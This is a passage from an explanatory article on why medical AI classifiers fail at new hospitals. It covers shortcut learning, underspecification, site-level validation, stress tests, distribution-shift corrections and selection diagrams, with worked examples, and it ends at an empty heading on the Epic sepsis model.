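A system overfits its study population when it relies on a pattern that holds throughout that population but not where people will use the system. A team can split its data by patient, fix its analysis in advance, test a single version on thousands of independent cases, and still be badly wrong about how the system will perform at the next hospital. Testing on fresh cases from the same source would reveal a score that developers had inflated by reusing a test set, but it can't reveal this problem, because the fresh cases contain the same pattern.

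### A classifier that detects only the hospital

Suppose developers train a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 400 of the patients from Hospital A have pneumonia but only 20 of those from Hospital B. The classifier learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray by the look of the image, without learning anything about lungs, and flags every X-ray from Hospital A as pneumonia.

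| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Without pneumonia | 600 | 980 | 1,580 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% | 62% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The pooled AUC compares 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In 392,000 pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Hospital A and the other from Hospital B, so the classifier orders them correctly. In 12,000 pairs it is the other way round. The remaining 259,600 pairs come from a single hospital, where every patient gets the same score, and these ties count half:

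$$\text{AUC} = \frac{392{,}000 + 0.5 \times 259{,}600}{663{,}600} \approx 0.79.$$

If the developers set aside a fifth of the pooled X-rays at random, the classifier will score about 0.79 on those too. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that a model can have the lowest possible expected error on one distribution, perform almost perfectly there, and fail on another. The proof concerns the expected error over the whole distribution, so the failure is not due to a shortage of training cases.

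In the training data, knowing the hospital does help predict pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are 400 to 600 at Hospital A and 20 to 980 at Hospital B, about 33 times lower. Training that rewards agreement with the reference answers will therefore favour using the hospital if the images reveal it. But a physician at Hospital A already knows where she works, and a flag based on the hospital doesn't help her identify which of her patients are ill. At a third hospital, the classifier might flag everyone or no one, depending on whether the images there look more like Hospital A's or Hospital B's.

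The shortcut here is the appearance of the X-ray. The hospital is a confounder because it influences both that appearance and, through the patients it admits, the chance of pneumonia.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained neural networks on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, with separate patients for training and testing, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for an external test. The networks had these AUCs:

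| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who trained on both sources and ran the usual held-out test would have reported an AUC of 0.931, but the same network's AUCs within the two hospitals were only 0.805 and 0.733. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. The published error rates imply that in about 74% of the pairs of patients with and without pneumonia in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with the same AUCs within each hospital, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.93. Recognising the hospital can therefore account for the entire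 gain from pooling.

Training on both sources did no visible harm in Indiana, where 0.815 was the best of the three results. The lead over the other two networks may be chance, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled test result of 0.931 overstated how well the network would work in Indiana. At 95% sensitivity, the network's specificity was 71% on the pooled test and 23% in Indiana. Both figures overstate performance, because the team chose the threshold for each test set using that set's own answers.

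To test the suspected cause, Zech and colleagues then drew five groups of 20,000 patients, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. In each group, half the patients came from each hospital and the overall pneumonia prevalence was 5%.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
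| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the pooled test, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia. The decline in Indiana is less certain because it is based on 39 cases. But the improvement on the pooled test is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, since only the hospital had been made more informative.

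Another network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. DeGrave and colleagues later found that classifiers for COVID-19 on chest X-rays also relied on such shortcuts.

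### Selection, equipment and labels

The hospitals differed so much in prevalence partly because their data came from different kinds of patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

Selection can also create a shortcut within a single hospital. Suppose an archive holds 400 X-rays of patients with suspected pneumonia, 300 of whom have it, and 600 routine X-rays of patients awaiting hip surgery, none of whom have it. A classifier that recognises the surgical patients and flags everyone else has 100% sensitivity and 86% specificity. At a clinic that X-rays only people with suspected pneumonia, it would flag every patient. The association between awaiting hip surgery and not having pneumonia comes from the hospital's two reasons for taking X-rays,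 not from any protective effect of hip trouble.

Patients selected in different ways are often imaged on different equipment. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a neural network correctly identified which department an image came from in all 6,254 test cases. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could use the make of the machine as a clue to the diagnosis. This problem can arise even when a hospital develops a classifier only for its own use.

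A piece of equipment can also make a classifier generalize poorly when it isn't associated with the disease. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) tests both cases with photographs of faces. When hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data and the correlation was reversed in the test data, a network's predictions reversed too. When everyone in the training data had black hair, hair colour contained no information about gender, but the network was still less confident on people with grey hair. A hospital with one scanner is an example of the second case. Knowing which scanner took an image doesn't help predict who has pneumonia, but a classifier trained on the hospital's images may still depend on how that scanner renders a lung.

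Labels can record something other than the condition. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiologists' reports by hand and used them to train a program to label Mount Sinai's X-rays from the text of their reports. The program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. If radiologists hedge more about blurred images, a network that flags blur will agree with the labels in both the training and held-out data, and its score will measure how well it predicts radiologists' wording.

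*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* suggests how much the reference standard could matter. The researchers ran four common types of network on a public collection of X-rays from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, then on data from Hainan, where the diagnosis combined tests for the pathogen, radiology and clinical findings. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by as much as 0.19, and for viral pneumonia by as much as 0.32. The researchers conclude that the good results on the public data were spurious. That is plausible, but the patients and scanners also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the reference standard.

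Even a correctly labeled X-ray may be unsuitable for training or testing if it was taken after treatment began. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that the tubes appear in many NIH X-rays with that diagnosis. A network can score well by detecting the tube, but it would then miss the untreated collapsed lungs that an emergency department needs to find. It could still pass a test on another hospital's archive, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes.

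### Underspecification

In the two-hospital example the training data favour the shortcut. In other cases the data don't distinguish the shortcut from the real sign. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Department of Defence, gives an example from farming. An unbalanced experiment measures crop yields in a sunny patch and a dark patch. One model explains the yields by a steady effect of fertiliser plus a fixed difference for light. Another uses fertiliser alone, with an S-shaped curve. Both fit the data well but predict different yields for combinations of light and fertiliser that the experiment didn't cover.

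D'Amour and colleagues called the machine-learning version of this problem underspecification, in which many models perform equally well on held-out data but differently elsewhere. Large neural networks are especially prone to it because they have so many adjustable numbers, nearly 7 million in the one Zech and colleagues used. Random starting values and the order of the training cases help determine which of the many equally good settings training produces.

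Suppose that at Hospital A a shadow on the lung agrees with the reference answer in 90% of cases, and so does a mark left by the portable scanner. One version of the classifier uses the shadow, another uses the mark, and both are 90% accurate on held-out data from Hospital A. At Hospital B the shadow is just as informative, but the mark appears on half the X-rays, whether or not the patient is ill. The first version is still 90% accurate there, while the second is 50% accurate. If the two versions made errors equally often at Hospital A, the developers could not have learned which one to choose by testing more held-out cases from that hospital.

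A successful external test is evidence only for the version tested. If the developers retrain on the same data with the same settings, they may get a version that relies on different patterns. They can estimate this risk by training ten versions that differ only in their random starting values and testing them all on data from another hospital. If the versions score between 89% and 91% at the original hospital but between 60% and 90% at the other, the training data don't determine which patterns a version learns, and the difference affects how well it works at a new hospital.

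### Shortcuts in text

*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that judges whether customers' emails are positive. Half the emails come from a company with good service and contain the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A model that reads only the signature could reach 90% accuracy, while a simpler one that responds to words such as "great" and "mediocre" gets 75%.

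They treat this as a failure of internal validity because the conclusion that the first model is better at judging sentiment is false even for the emails in the study. The narrower claim that it labels about 90% of such emails correctly is true. A test can therefore be internally valid for a claim about accuracy but not for a claim about what the model has learned, and people usually rely on the claim about learning when they expect the accuracy to hold elsewhere.

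In one real case, BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, was trained to find statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the test set, 62.5% of the relations it extracted were correct. When experts checked 30 of its most confident extractions from other abstracts, only 6 were correct.

To test whether BioBERT relied on superficial patterns, Elangovan and colleagues fitted small decision trees that used features such as the distance between the protein names and certain trigger words. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A tree fitted to the correct answers on the test set reached 0.55. A tree fitted to BioBERT's answers reached 0.73 on the same texts and 0.85 on its confident reports from new abstracts. The superficial patterns therefore predicted BioBERT's answers better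 than they predicted the correct ones. In a second task, about proteins and chemicals, no tree scored above 0.50, and the team found no clear pattern. BioBERT may still have relied on superficial patterns in that task, because a small tree can detect only a few dominant patterns among the features someone has thought to include.

Lower prevalence could also explain the fall from 62.5% to 20%. In the test set, 44 of 352 candidate pairs were real phosphorylation relations. BioBERT reported 24 pairs, of which 15 (62.5%) were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would drop to 20% in texts where about 2% of candidate pairs were real. The restriction to confident reports should have raised the figure, which counts against this explanation, but the 30 checked reports can't settle the matter. Checking a random sample of all candidate pairs, including those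 BioBERT did not report, would also have given its sensitivity and specificity.

### A failure with two explanations

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) used data from several independent trials of antipsychotic medication to predict how patients with schizophrenia would fare. The models were highly accurate within the trial used to develop them but no better than chance in other trials. Training on all the trials but one did not improve predictions for the one left out. The team suggested that the trials differed too much from one another.

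In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) thought the models might have had too many predictors, with 137 or 217 for between 1,032 and 1,414 training patients. With that many, useless predictors that happen to fit the training patients can hide the weak signals in the useful ones. To test this, the team pooled patients from 18 trials and drew training and test sets at random, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and chance gives 0.50. When the team added 104 columns of random numbers to the predictors, balanced accuracy fell to 0.53.

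They also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, using a combination of five models and the 33 predictors. For 16 of them, the score lay within the range expected for a randomly chosen test set of the same size, so the boundaries between trials evidently mattered little here. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports modest success across quite different patients. Its models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% in people with established schizophrenia and people in a first episode of psychosis, and 64% to 66% when each model was tested on the other group.

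Hieronymus and colleagues have shown that having too many predictors is enough to produce the failure reported in *Science*, but not that it caused that failure. All their trials tested two related drugs, so ordinary clinics may differ from one another more than these trials do. Developers can detect an excess of predictors with a held-out test inside one trial, and fix it by using fewer predictors or more patients. But more patients from the same trials won't help if the trials differ in how symptoms relate to outcomes.

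### How often performance falls elsewhere

Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises a systematic review of externally tested algorithms for radiological diagnosis. Performance fell in the external test for 81% of the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of them and by at least 0.10 for 24%. Only 83 of the 6,018 papers the reviewers considered had used external data, and nobody knows how the algorithms in the others would have performed on such data.

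*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is a newer review of systems with regulatory approval or already in clinical use. It selected 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, from 296,499 articles. Systems used in the country or city where they were developed had an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 77.3% for clinicians on the same cases. Elsewhere, the systems averaged 74.1% and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

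The home and away averages, which differ by 8.8 points, come from different studies, of different systems and diseases. No one followed a single system from one place to the other, so the difference doesn't measure how much a typical system loses when it moves. The comparison with clinicians is more informative, because the systems and clinicians were tested on the same patients. The review covers few systems based on large language models because its search ended in January 2024.

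Chen and colleagues overstate the results from outside the study population by describing them as parity with clinicians. In lower-middle-income countries, the systems averaged 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%, a difference that was also not significant (P = 0.48). But only about eight groups of patients came from these countries, so a real deficit of 5.5 points would probably go undetected.

### Scoring each site, then leaving sites out

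An evaluator can check for overfitting to the study population without examining the system's internals if the data include where, when and with what equipment each case was collected. The simplest check is to compute the AUC separately for each site. In the two-hospital example, the AUC drops from 0.79 in the pooled data to 0.50 within each hospital, and the threshold in use flags everyone at one hospital and no one at the other. A pooled AUC well above all the within-site values means that differences between sites are inflating it. If the pooled and within-site values are similar, the mix of sites is not inflating the AUC, but the system may still rely on a shortcut within each site. For the Mount Sinai data, an evaluator would also need to compute the AUC separately by department and scanner.

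Within-site scores still come from sites that contributed training data. Developers imitate a new site by training on all the sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. Keevers explains the difference with school marks. If researchers leave out single students, they learn how well a model predicts the marks of new students at schools it has already seen. They must leave out whole schools to learn how well it predicts marks at a new school.

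Leaving out a site also removes training cases, and a small site gives a noisy score, so the evaluator should follow Hieronymus and colleagues in comparing each result with random splits of the same sizes. If the system does worse on the left-out sites than on the random splits, it depends on something that varies between sites, though the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is a shortcut, the labels, or patients who are harder to diagnose. If it does equally well on both, the evaluator can be more confident about a new site of a similar kind, though five hospitals are still a small sample.

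Leaving sites out does not detect a shortcut that all the sites share, such as the chest tubes. It also tests several versions of the system but not the final one, which developers train on all the data. Because of underspecification, the final version may behave differently from those tested. If developers keep adjusting their method until the scores on the left-out sites improve, they are overfitting to those sites, as they would to any reused test set.

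### Predicting the answer without the evidence

Another check is to measure how well a model does without the part of the input that matters. The evaluator covers the lungs in every X-ray and trains a classifier on what remains, or gives a simple model only the hospital, scanner and department. On held-out data, these models should do little better than chance. If they do much better, the data contain a shortcut, and the evaluator should compare the system's AUC with theirs instead of with 0.50, the AUC of chance. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 from the hospital alone, which makes an AUC of 0.931 much less impressive.

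A high baseline shows that the system could use the shortcut, not that it does. Some of these associations are also legitimate. Age, for example, helps predict pneumonia, and a physician would consider it too. A low baseline is reassuring only about the information given to the simple model. Image processing can leave traces in every part of an X-ray, including the lungs, but a simple model can't use processing details that nobody recorded. This check also misses a dependence on equipment that was the same for all patients, as in the hospital with one scanner.

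### Testing subgroups

A system can do well on average and still work badly for some groups. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake news detectors on a Chinese dataset with nine topics. One detector was right in 88.65% of all cases, but its accuracy was 97.37% on military news and only 75.00% on science news, so its average would mislead someone who wanted to check science news. Two others had nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics.

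The lowest score among many groups is partly due to chance, as is the highest score among many versions of a system. If a system's true accuracy is 90% in each of nine groups, and the test includes 100 cases from each, the lowest of the nine scores will average about 85.5%.

Results for ordinary subgroups can also conceal a shortcut. A system that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes may do equally well for men and women, and for old and young patients. An evaluator can expose the shortcut by testing the system on groups where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, here patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, and patients with a tube whose lung has recovered. Such cases are rare in most archives, which is why the shortcut works there. The evaluator may have to collect them deliberately, and can score them separately only if the data identify them.

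### Stress tests

A stress test deliberately breaks the suspected pattern. The simplest way is to select cases from the existing data. In the two-hospital example, the evaluator could take 20 patients with pneumonia and 20 without from each hospital. Hospital and disease are unrelated in this sample, so the classifier's AUC falls to 0.50. A classifier that recognises pneumonia would keep most of its performance. These 80 cases are enough to expose a classifier that relies only on the hospital, but too few to detect one that relies on it a little.

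Other stress tests change the input. The evaluator can move the metal token from one X-ray to another, or add the signature "FROM-ORG-A" to an angry email. The right answer stays the same, so if the output changes, the system was responding to the token or signature. Because nothing else changed, this is more direct evidence than any comparison between groups of patients. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend small edits that do change the right answer, such as replacing "great" with "terrible". They would count a case as correct only if the system gets both the original and the edited version right.

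An edit can mislead if it produces something the system has never seen. If the evaluator hides the token under a black square and the score drops, the square itself may have caused the drop. As a control, the evaluator can put the same square over an empty corner of the image. Accuracy on a stress test also doesn't predict accuracy at any hospital, because the test's matched groups of 20 don't reflect the mix of patients a hospital sees.

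Stress tests cover only the patterns that someone suspects. For example, Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with inverted colours, so air appeared white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had already sorted X-rays from two departments without error.

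## Estimating performance in the target environment

A hospital that has ruled out every shortcut it can think of still needs to know how often a classifier will be right about its own patients. The surest way to measure this is to label a sample of its own X-rays and count the classifier's errors. If the hospital has to choose a product before its radiologists have time to label any X-rays, it can make an estimate by combining the published test results with unlabelled X-rays from its archive. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the hospital's patients differ from those in the published test.

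### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the study population and the target environment in how often inputs or answers occur, or in how they are related. Let $x$ be an input, such as an X-ray, and $y$ the right answer. Let $p$ denote probabilities in the study population and $q$ those in the target environment.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer given an input stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ and $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$. For example, Hospital B might take more blurred X-rays than Hospital A, but X-rays that look the same are equally likely to come from a patient with pneumonia at both hospitals. In a label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ and $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$. For example, pneumonia may be more common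 in January than in August but look the same on an X-ray. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes in some other way, for example because Hospital B's radiologists call a faint shadow pneumonia and Hospital A's do not.

An evaluator can correct for a covariate shift or a label shift with unlabelled data from the target. Correcting for a concept shift requires labelled cases from the target, because Hospital B's unlabelled X-rays don't show how its radiologists would label them.

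The evaluator also has to know which kind of shift has occurred. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the task is impossible without some assumption about what the two populations share. In their example, a model's only input is whether the patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a coughing patient is more likely than usual to have pneumonia, so a correction for covariate shift would be wrong. If pneumonia still causes a cough as often as before, a correction for label shift would work. Following earlier work, Lipton and colleagues link covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis usually involves predicting causes from effects, since diseases cause symptoms.

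### Reweighting the study's results

Suppose Hospital A tests another classifier on 1,000 X-rays, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The classifier is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, so it gets 760 + 120 = 880 right, or 88%. At Hospital B, 30% of X-rays are easy and 70% are hard. If the classifier does equally well on each kind there, its accuracy will be

$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 70.5\%.$$

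The same calculation works for any number of kinds. Let $r(x)$ be the error rate on inputs of kind $x$. The error rate in the target environment is

$$R_q = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the study population, with each case weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$. An easy X-ray counts as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of a case, and a hard one as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 cases. The formula uses the share of each kind of X-ray at Hospital B, but no labels from there.

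The estimate now depends mostly on the 200 hard X-rays, so it is less precise. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.375^2 + 200 \times 3.5^2} \approx 390.$$

The 1,000 test cases carry about as much information about Hospital B as 390 cases drawn at random there. This figure is approximate because it ignores that scores vary more on hard cases than on easy ones. Adding up the variance for each kind of case gives a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval of 65.7% to 75.3%, compared with 86.0% to 90.0% for the original 88%. If Hospital A had known Hospital B's mix in advance, it could have labelled 160 easy and 840 hard X-rays and reduced the standard error to 1.3 points.

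The mix of easy and hard X-rays can also change which classifier is best. A second classifier that is right on 90% of easy X-rays and 75% of hard ones would score 87% at Hospital A, one point below the first classifier, but 79.5% at Hospital B, nine points above the first. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) therefore recommends weighting the results whenever developers use them to choose or tune a model for a different population.

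X-rays vary too much for anyone to count how often each possible image occurs, so Steingrimsson and colleagues estimate the weights with a second model, which predicts whether a case comes from the study or the target. If the pooled data contain equal numbers from each, and the model gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the target, the case's weight is the odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method works even if the classifier being tested performs poorly.

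This method would probably fail if the inputs were whole X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise hospitals, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Odds based on such a model would be close to zero for nearly every case from the study. The evaluator has to choose a few features instead. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature a prediction error modifier if the model's errors vary with it. The features that matter are prediction error modifiers that also differ in frequency between the two populations, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. If the evaluator leaves out an important one, the estimate will be wrong.

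### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing from the study. Suppose 10% of Hospital B's X-rays are of children, whom Hospital A never X-rays, while 30% are easy X-rays of adults and 60% are hard X-rays of adults. The weight for children would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. Adults contribute 0.3 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 64.5 points to the overall accuracy, and children could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the study implies only that accuracy is between 64.5% and 74.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Hospital B therefore has to test the classifier on children before using it on them.

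Cases that are merely rare in the study cause a milder version of the problem. If Hospital A had tested only ten hard X-rays, those ten would determine most of the estimate. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, note that a few large weights can greatly increase the variance. They propose combining models fitted with different degrees of weighting, which accepts some bias in return for more stable predictions.

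A high effective sample size does not prove that the weights are right, since giving every case a weight of 1 keeps the full sample size and corrects nothing. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two ways of weighting as the overlap between study and target shrinks. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with the paper's calibrated weights, but only from 899 to 644 with weights from a logistic model that failed to detect the shift. The bias with the logistic weights was four to seven times larger, and the share of their intervals that contained the true value fell to about 58%.

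Reweighting also fails if accuracy within a kind of X-ray changes between hospitals. If Hospital B's portable scanners blur hard X-rays in a new way, so that the classifier is right on only 45% of them, its overall accuracy there is 60%. The reweighted estimate is still 70.5%, and its interval excludes 60%. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays would estimate the 30/70 mix more precisely but would not reveal the error.

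*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several other ways to estimate performance without labels, some of which use the model's own confidence, and notes that such methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged. That assumption is more plausible for images than for tables of records. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the usual problem in computer vision is a change in the inputs, since people label different images consistently. In tables, the relation between inputs and answers often changes because the tables leave out variables that matter. This relation can also change for hospital X-rays, because the reference answer may depend on records and local practice.

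### Estimating prevalence from the flags

If only the frequency of the disease has changed, a hospital can estimate it from the classifier's outputs. Under label shift, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same. With prevalence $q$ in the target environment, the share of people flagged is

$$F = \text{sensitivity} \times q + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-q),$$

which rearranges to

$$q = \frac{F - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

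The original pneumonia classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose the screening clinic runs it on 1,000 people and it flags 116. The estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 2%. The clinic can then calculate that about 16% of flagged people have pneumonia, without diagnosing anyone.

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of categories. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, provided its outputs differ enough between categories for the equations to have a single solution. With two categories, sensitivity must differ from the false-alarm rate, and the closer they are, the more the formula magnifies chance variation. Even in this example, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0 to about 4.5%, so the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 0 to about 30%.

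The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of label shift. If the clinic instead assumed covariate shift, with the flag as the input, it would use Hospital A's pneumonia rates, which were 79% among flagged patients and 4.5% among unflagged patients. Applying those rates to the clinic's 116 flagged and 884 unflagged people gives a prevalence of 13%. The same 1,000 outputs therefore give an estimate of 2% under label shift and 13% under covariate shift, and the clinic can choose between them only if it knows how its patients differ from the hospital's.

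If the label shift assumption is wrong, a larger sample can make matters worse. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reports a simulation of sets of answers designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. They did so when label shift held, but when it didn't, sets that used the exact frequencies of the answers contained the right one less than 90% of the time at every sample size. Sets that allowed for uncertainty about those frequencies stayed above 90% in small and moderate samples because they were wide enough to make up for the error, but they lost this protection as the samples grew.

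### Diagrams that mark where populations differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, showed how to work out which results a researcher may carry over to a new setting and which the researcher must measure again. They call results that carry over transportable. Their theory concerns the effects of treatments, but the reasoning also applies to a classifier's accuracy.

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment helps 10 in 100 younger people and 2 in 100 older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it helps 7.6 in 100 there. If 40% of New Yorkers are younger, it should help 5.2 in 100 of them. In general,

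$$P^*(y|do(x)) = \sum_z P(y|do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $P$ refers to Los Angeles, $P^*$ to New York, $z$ is the age group, and $do(x)$ means that researchers assign treatment $x$ instead of observing who takes it.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is related to age, which does, so the trial shows different effects at different levels of proficiency. If New Yorkers are as old as people in Los Angeles but learn the language at a different age, the effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may well differ. Because the recorded data can be identical in both situations, Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

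Reweighting by a feature's overall frequency is also wrong if the treatment changes the feature. A drug might prevent heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, and it might lower cholesterol by different amounts in the two cities. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's assumptions for this case, researchers should weight the effect at each cholesterol level by how common that level is among New Yorkers who received the same amount of treatment.

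A selection diagram represents assumptions about how two populations differ. The researcher starts with an ordinary causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and adds a square marked S with an arrow to every variable whose value may arise differently in the two populations. If a variable has no arrow from S, the researcher is assuming that its value arises the same way in both.

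For the pneumonia classifier, the diagram could have arrows from pneumonia to the X-ray, from the type of scanner to the X-ray, and from the X-ray to the flag. Assume that staff choose the scanner without regard to whether the patient has pneumonia. What Hospital B has to measure depends on where S points:

| S points to | Meaning | What Hospital B must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The disease is more or less common | Prevalence |
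| Scanner | Hospital B uses the same types in different proportions | The share of X-rays from each type |
| X-ray | Hospital B produces images in a way Hospital A never did | Sensitivity and specificity, on labelled X-rays |

Suppose sensitivity at Hospital A was 95% on fixed machines and 75% on portable ones. If S points only to the scanner, a hospital that uses portable machines for half its X-rays can expect a sensitivity of 85%. If S also points to the X-ray, Hospital A's figures don't apply to that hospital.

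A selection diagram includes only the differences the evaluator knows about. An evaluator who doesn't know that Hospital B inverts the colours of its portable X-rays will leave out the arrow for that difference, and the calculation will be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. A cautious evaluator could draw an arrow from S to every variable, but then none of the original results could be applied to Hospital B, which would have to start its evaluation again.

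### From five sites to a sixth

When nobody knows enough to draw the diagram, the variation between sites already tested gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose a classifier's accuracy at five hospitals is 96%, 94%, 91%, 88% and 81%. The mean is 90%, and the standard deviation between hospitals is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{6^2 + 4^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 + 9^2}{4}} \approx 5.9 \text{ points}.$$

With only five hospitals, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, to allow for uncertainty about $s$ itself. The interval for the mean is

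$$90 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{5.9}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 83\% \text{ to } 97\%.$$

This describes the average over all hospitals like these five. Someone at a sixth hospital needs a prediction interval, which also includes the distance of one hospital from the average:

$$90 \pm 2.78 \times 5.9 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 90 \pm 18.$$

The prediction interval runs from about 72% to 108%, and should be cut off at 100% because higher values are impossible. Testing more hospitals would eventually shrink the interval for the mean to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still extend about 11.5 points on either side of the mean if hospitals kept varying as much.

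The calculation assumes that accuracies at different hospitals roughly follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to confirm this. It also assumes that the sites are exchangeable, meaning that before the test nobody had reason to expect the sixth hospital to do better or worse than the others. This second assumption fails if the sixth site is a rural clinic and the other five are university hospitals.

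Assuming only that the hospitals are exchangeable supports a weaker conclusion. Each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the chance that the sixth will score below 81%, the lowest of the first five results, is one in six. For a new hospital to have only a 5% chance of scoring below every earlier one, developers would first have to test the system at 19 hospitals, and medical AI studies rarely include close to that many.

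### The Epic sepsis model

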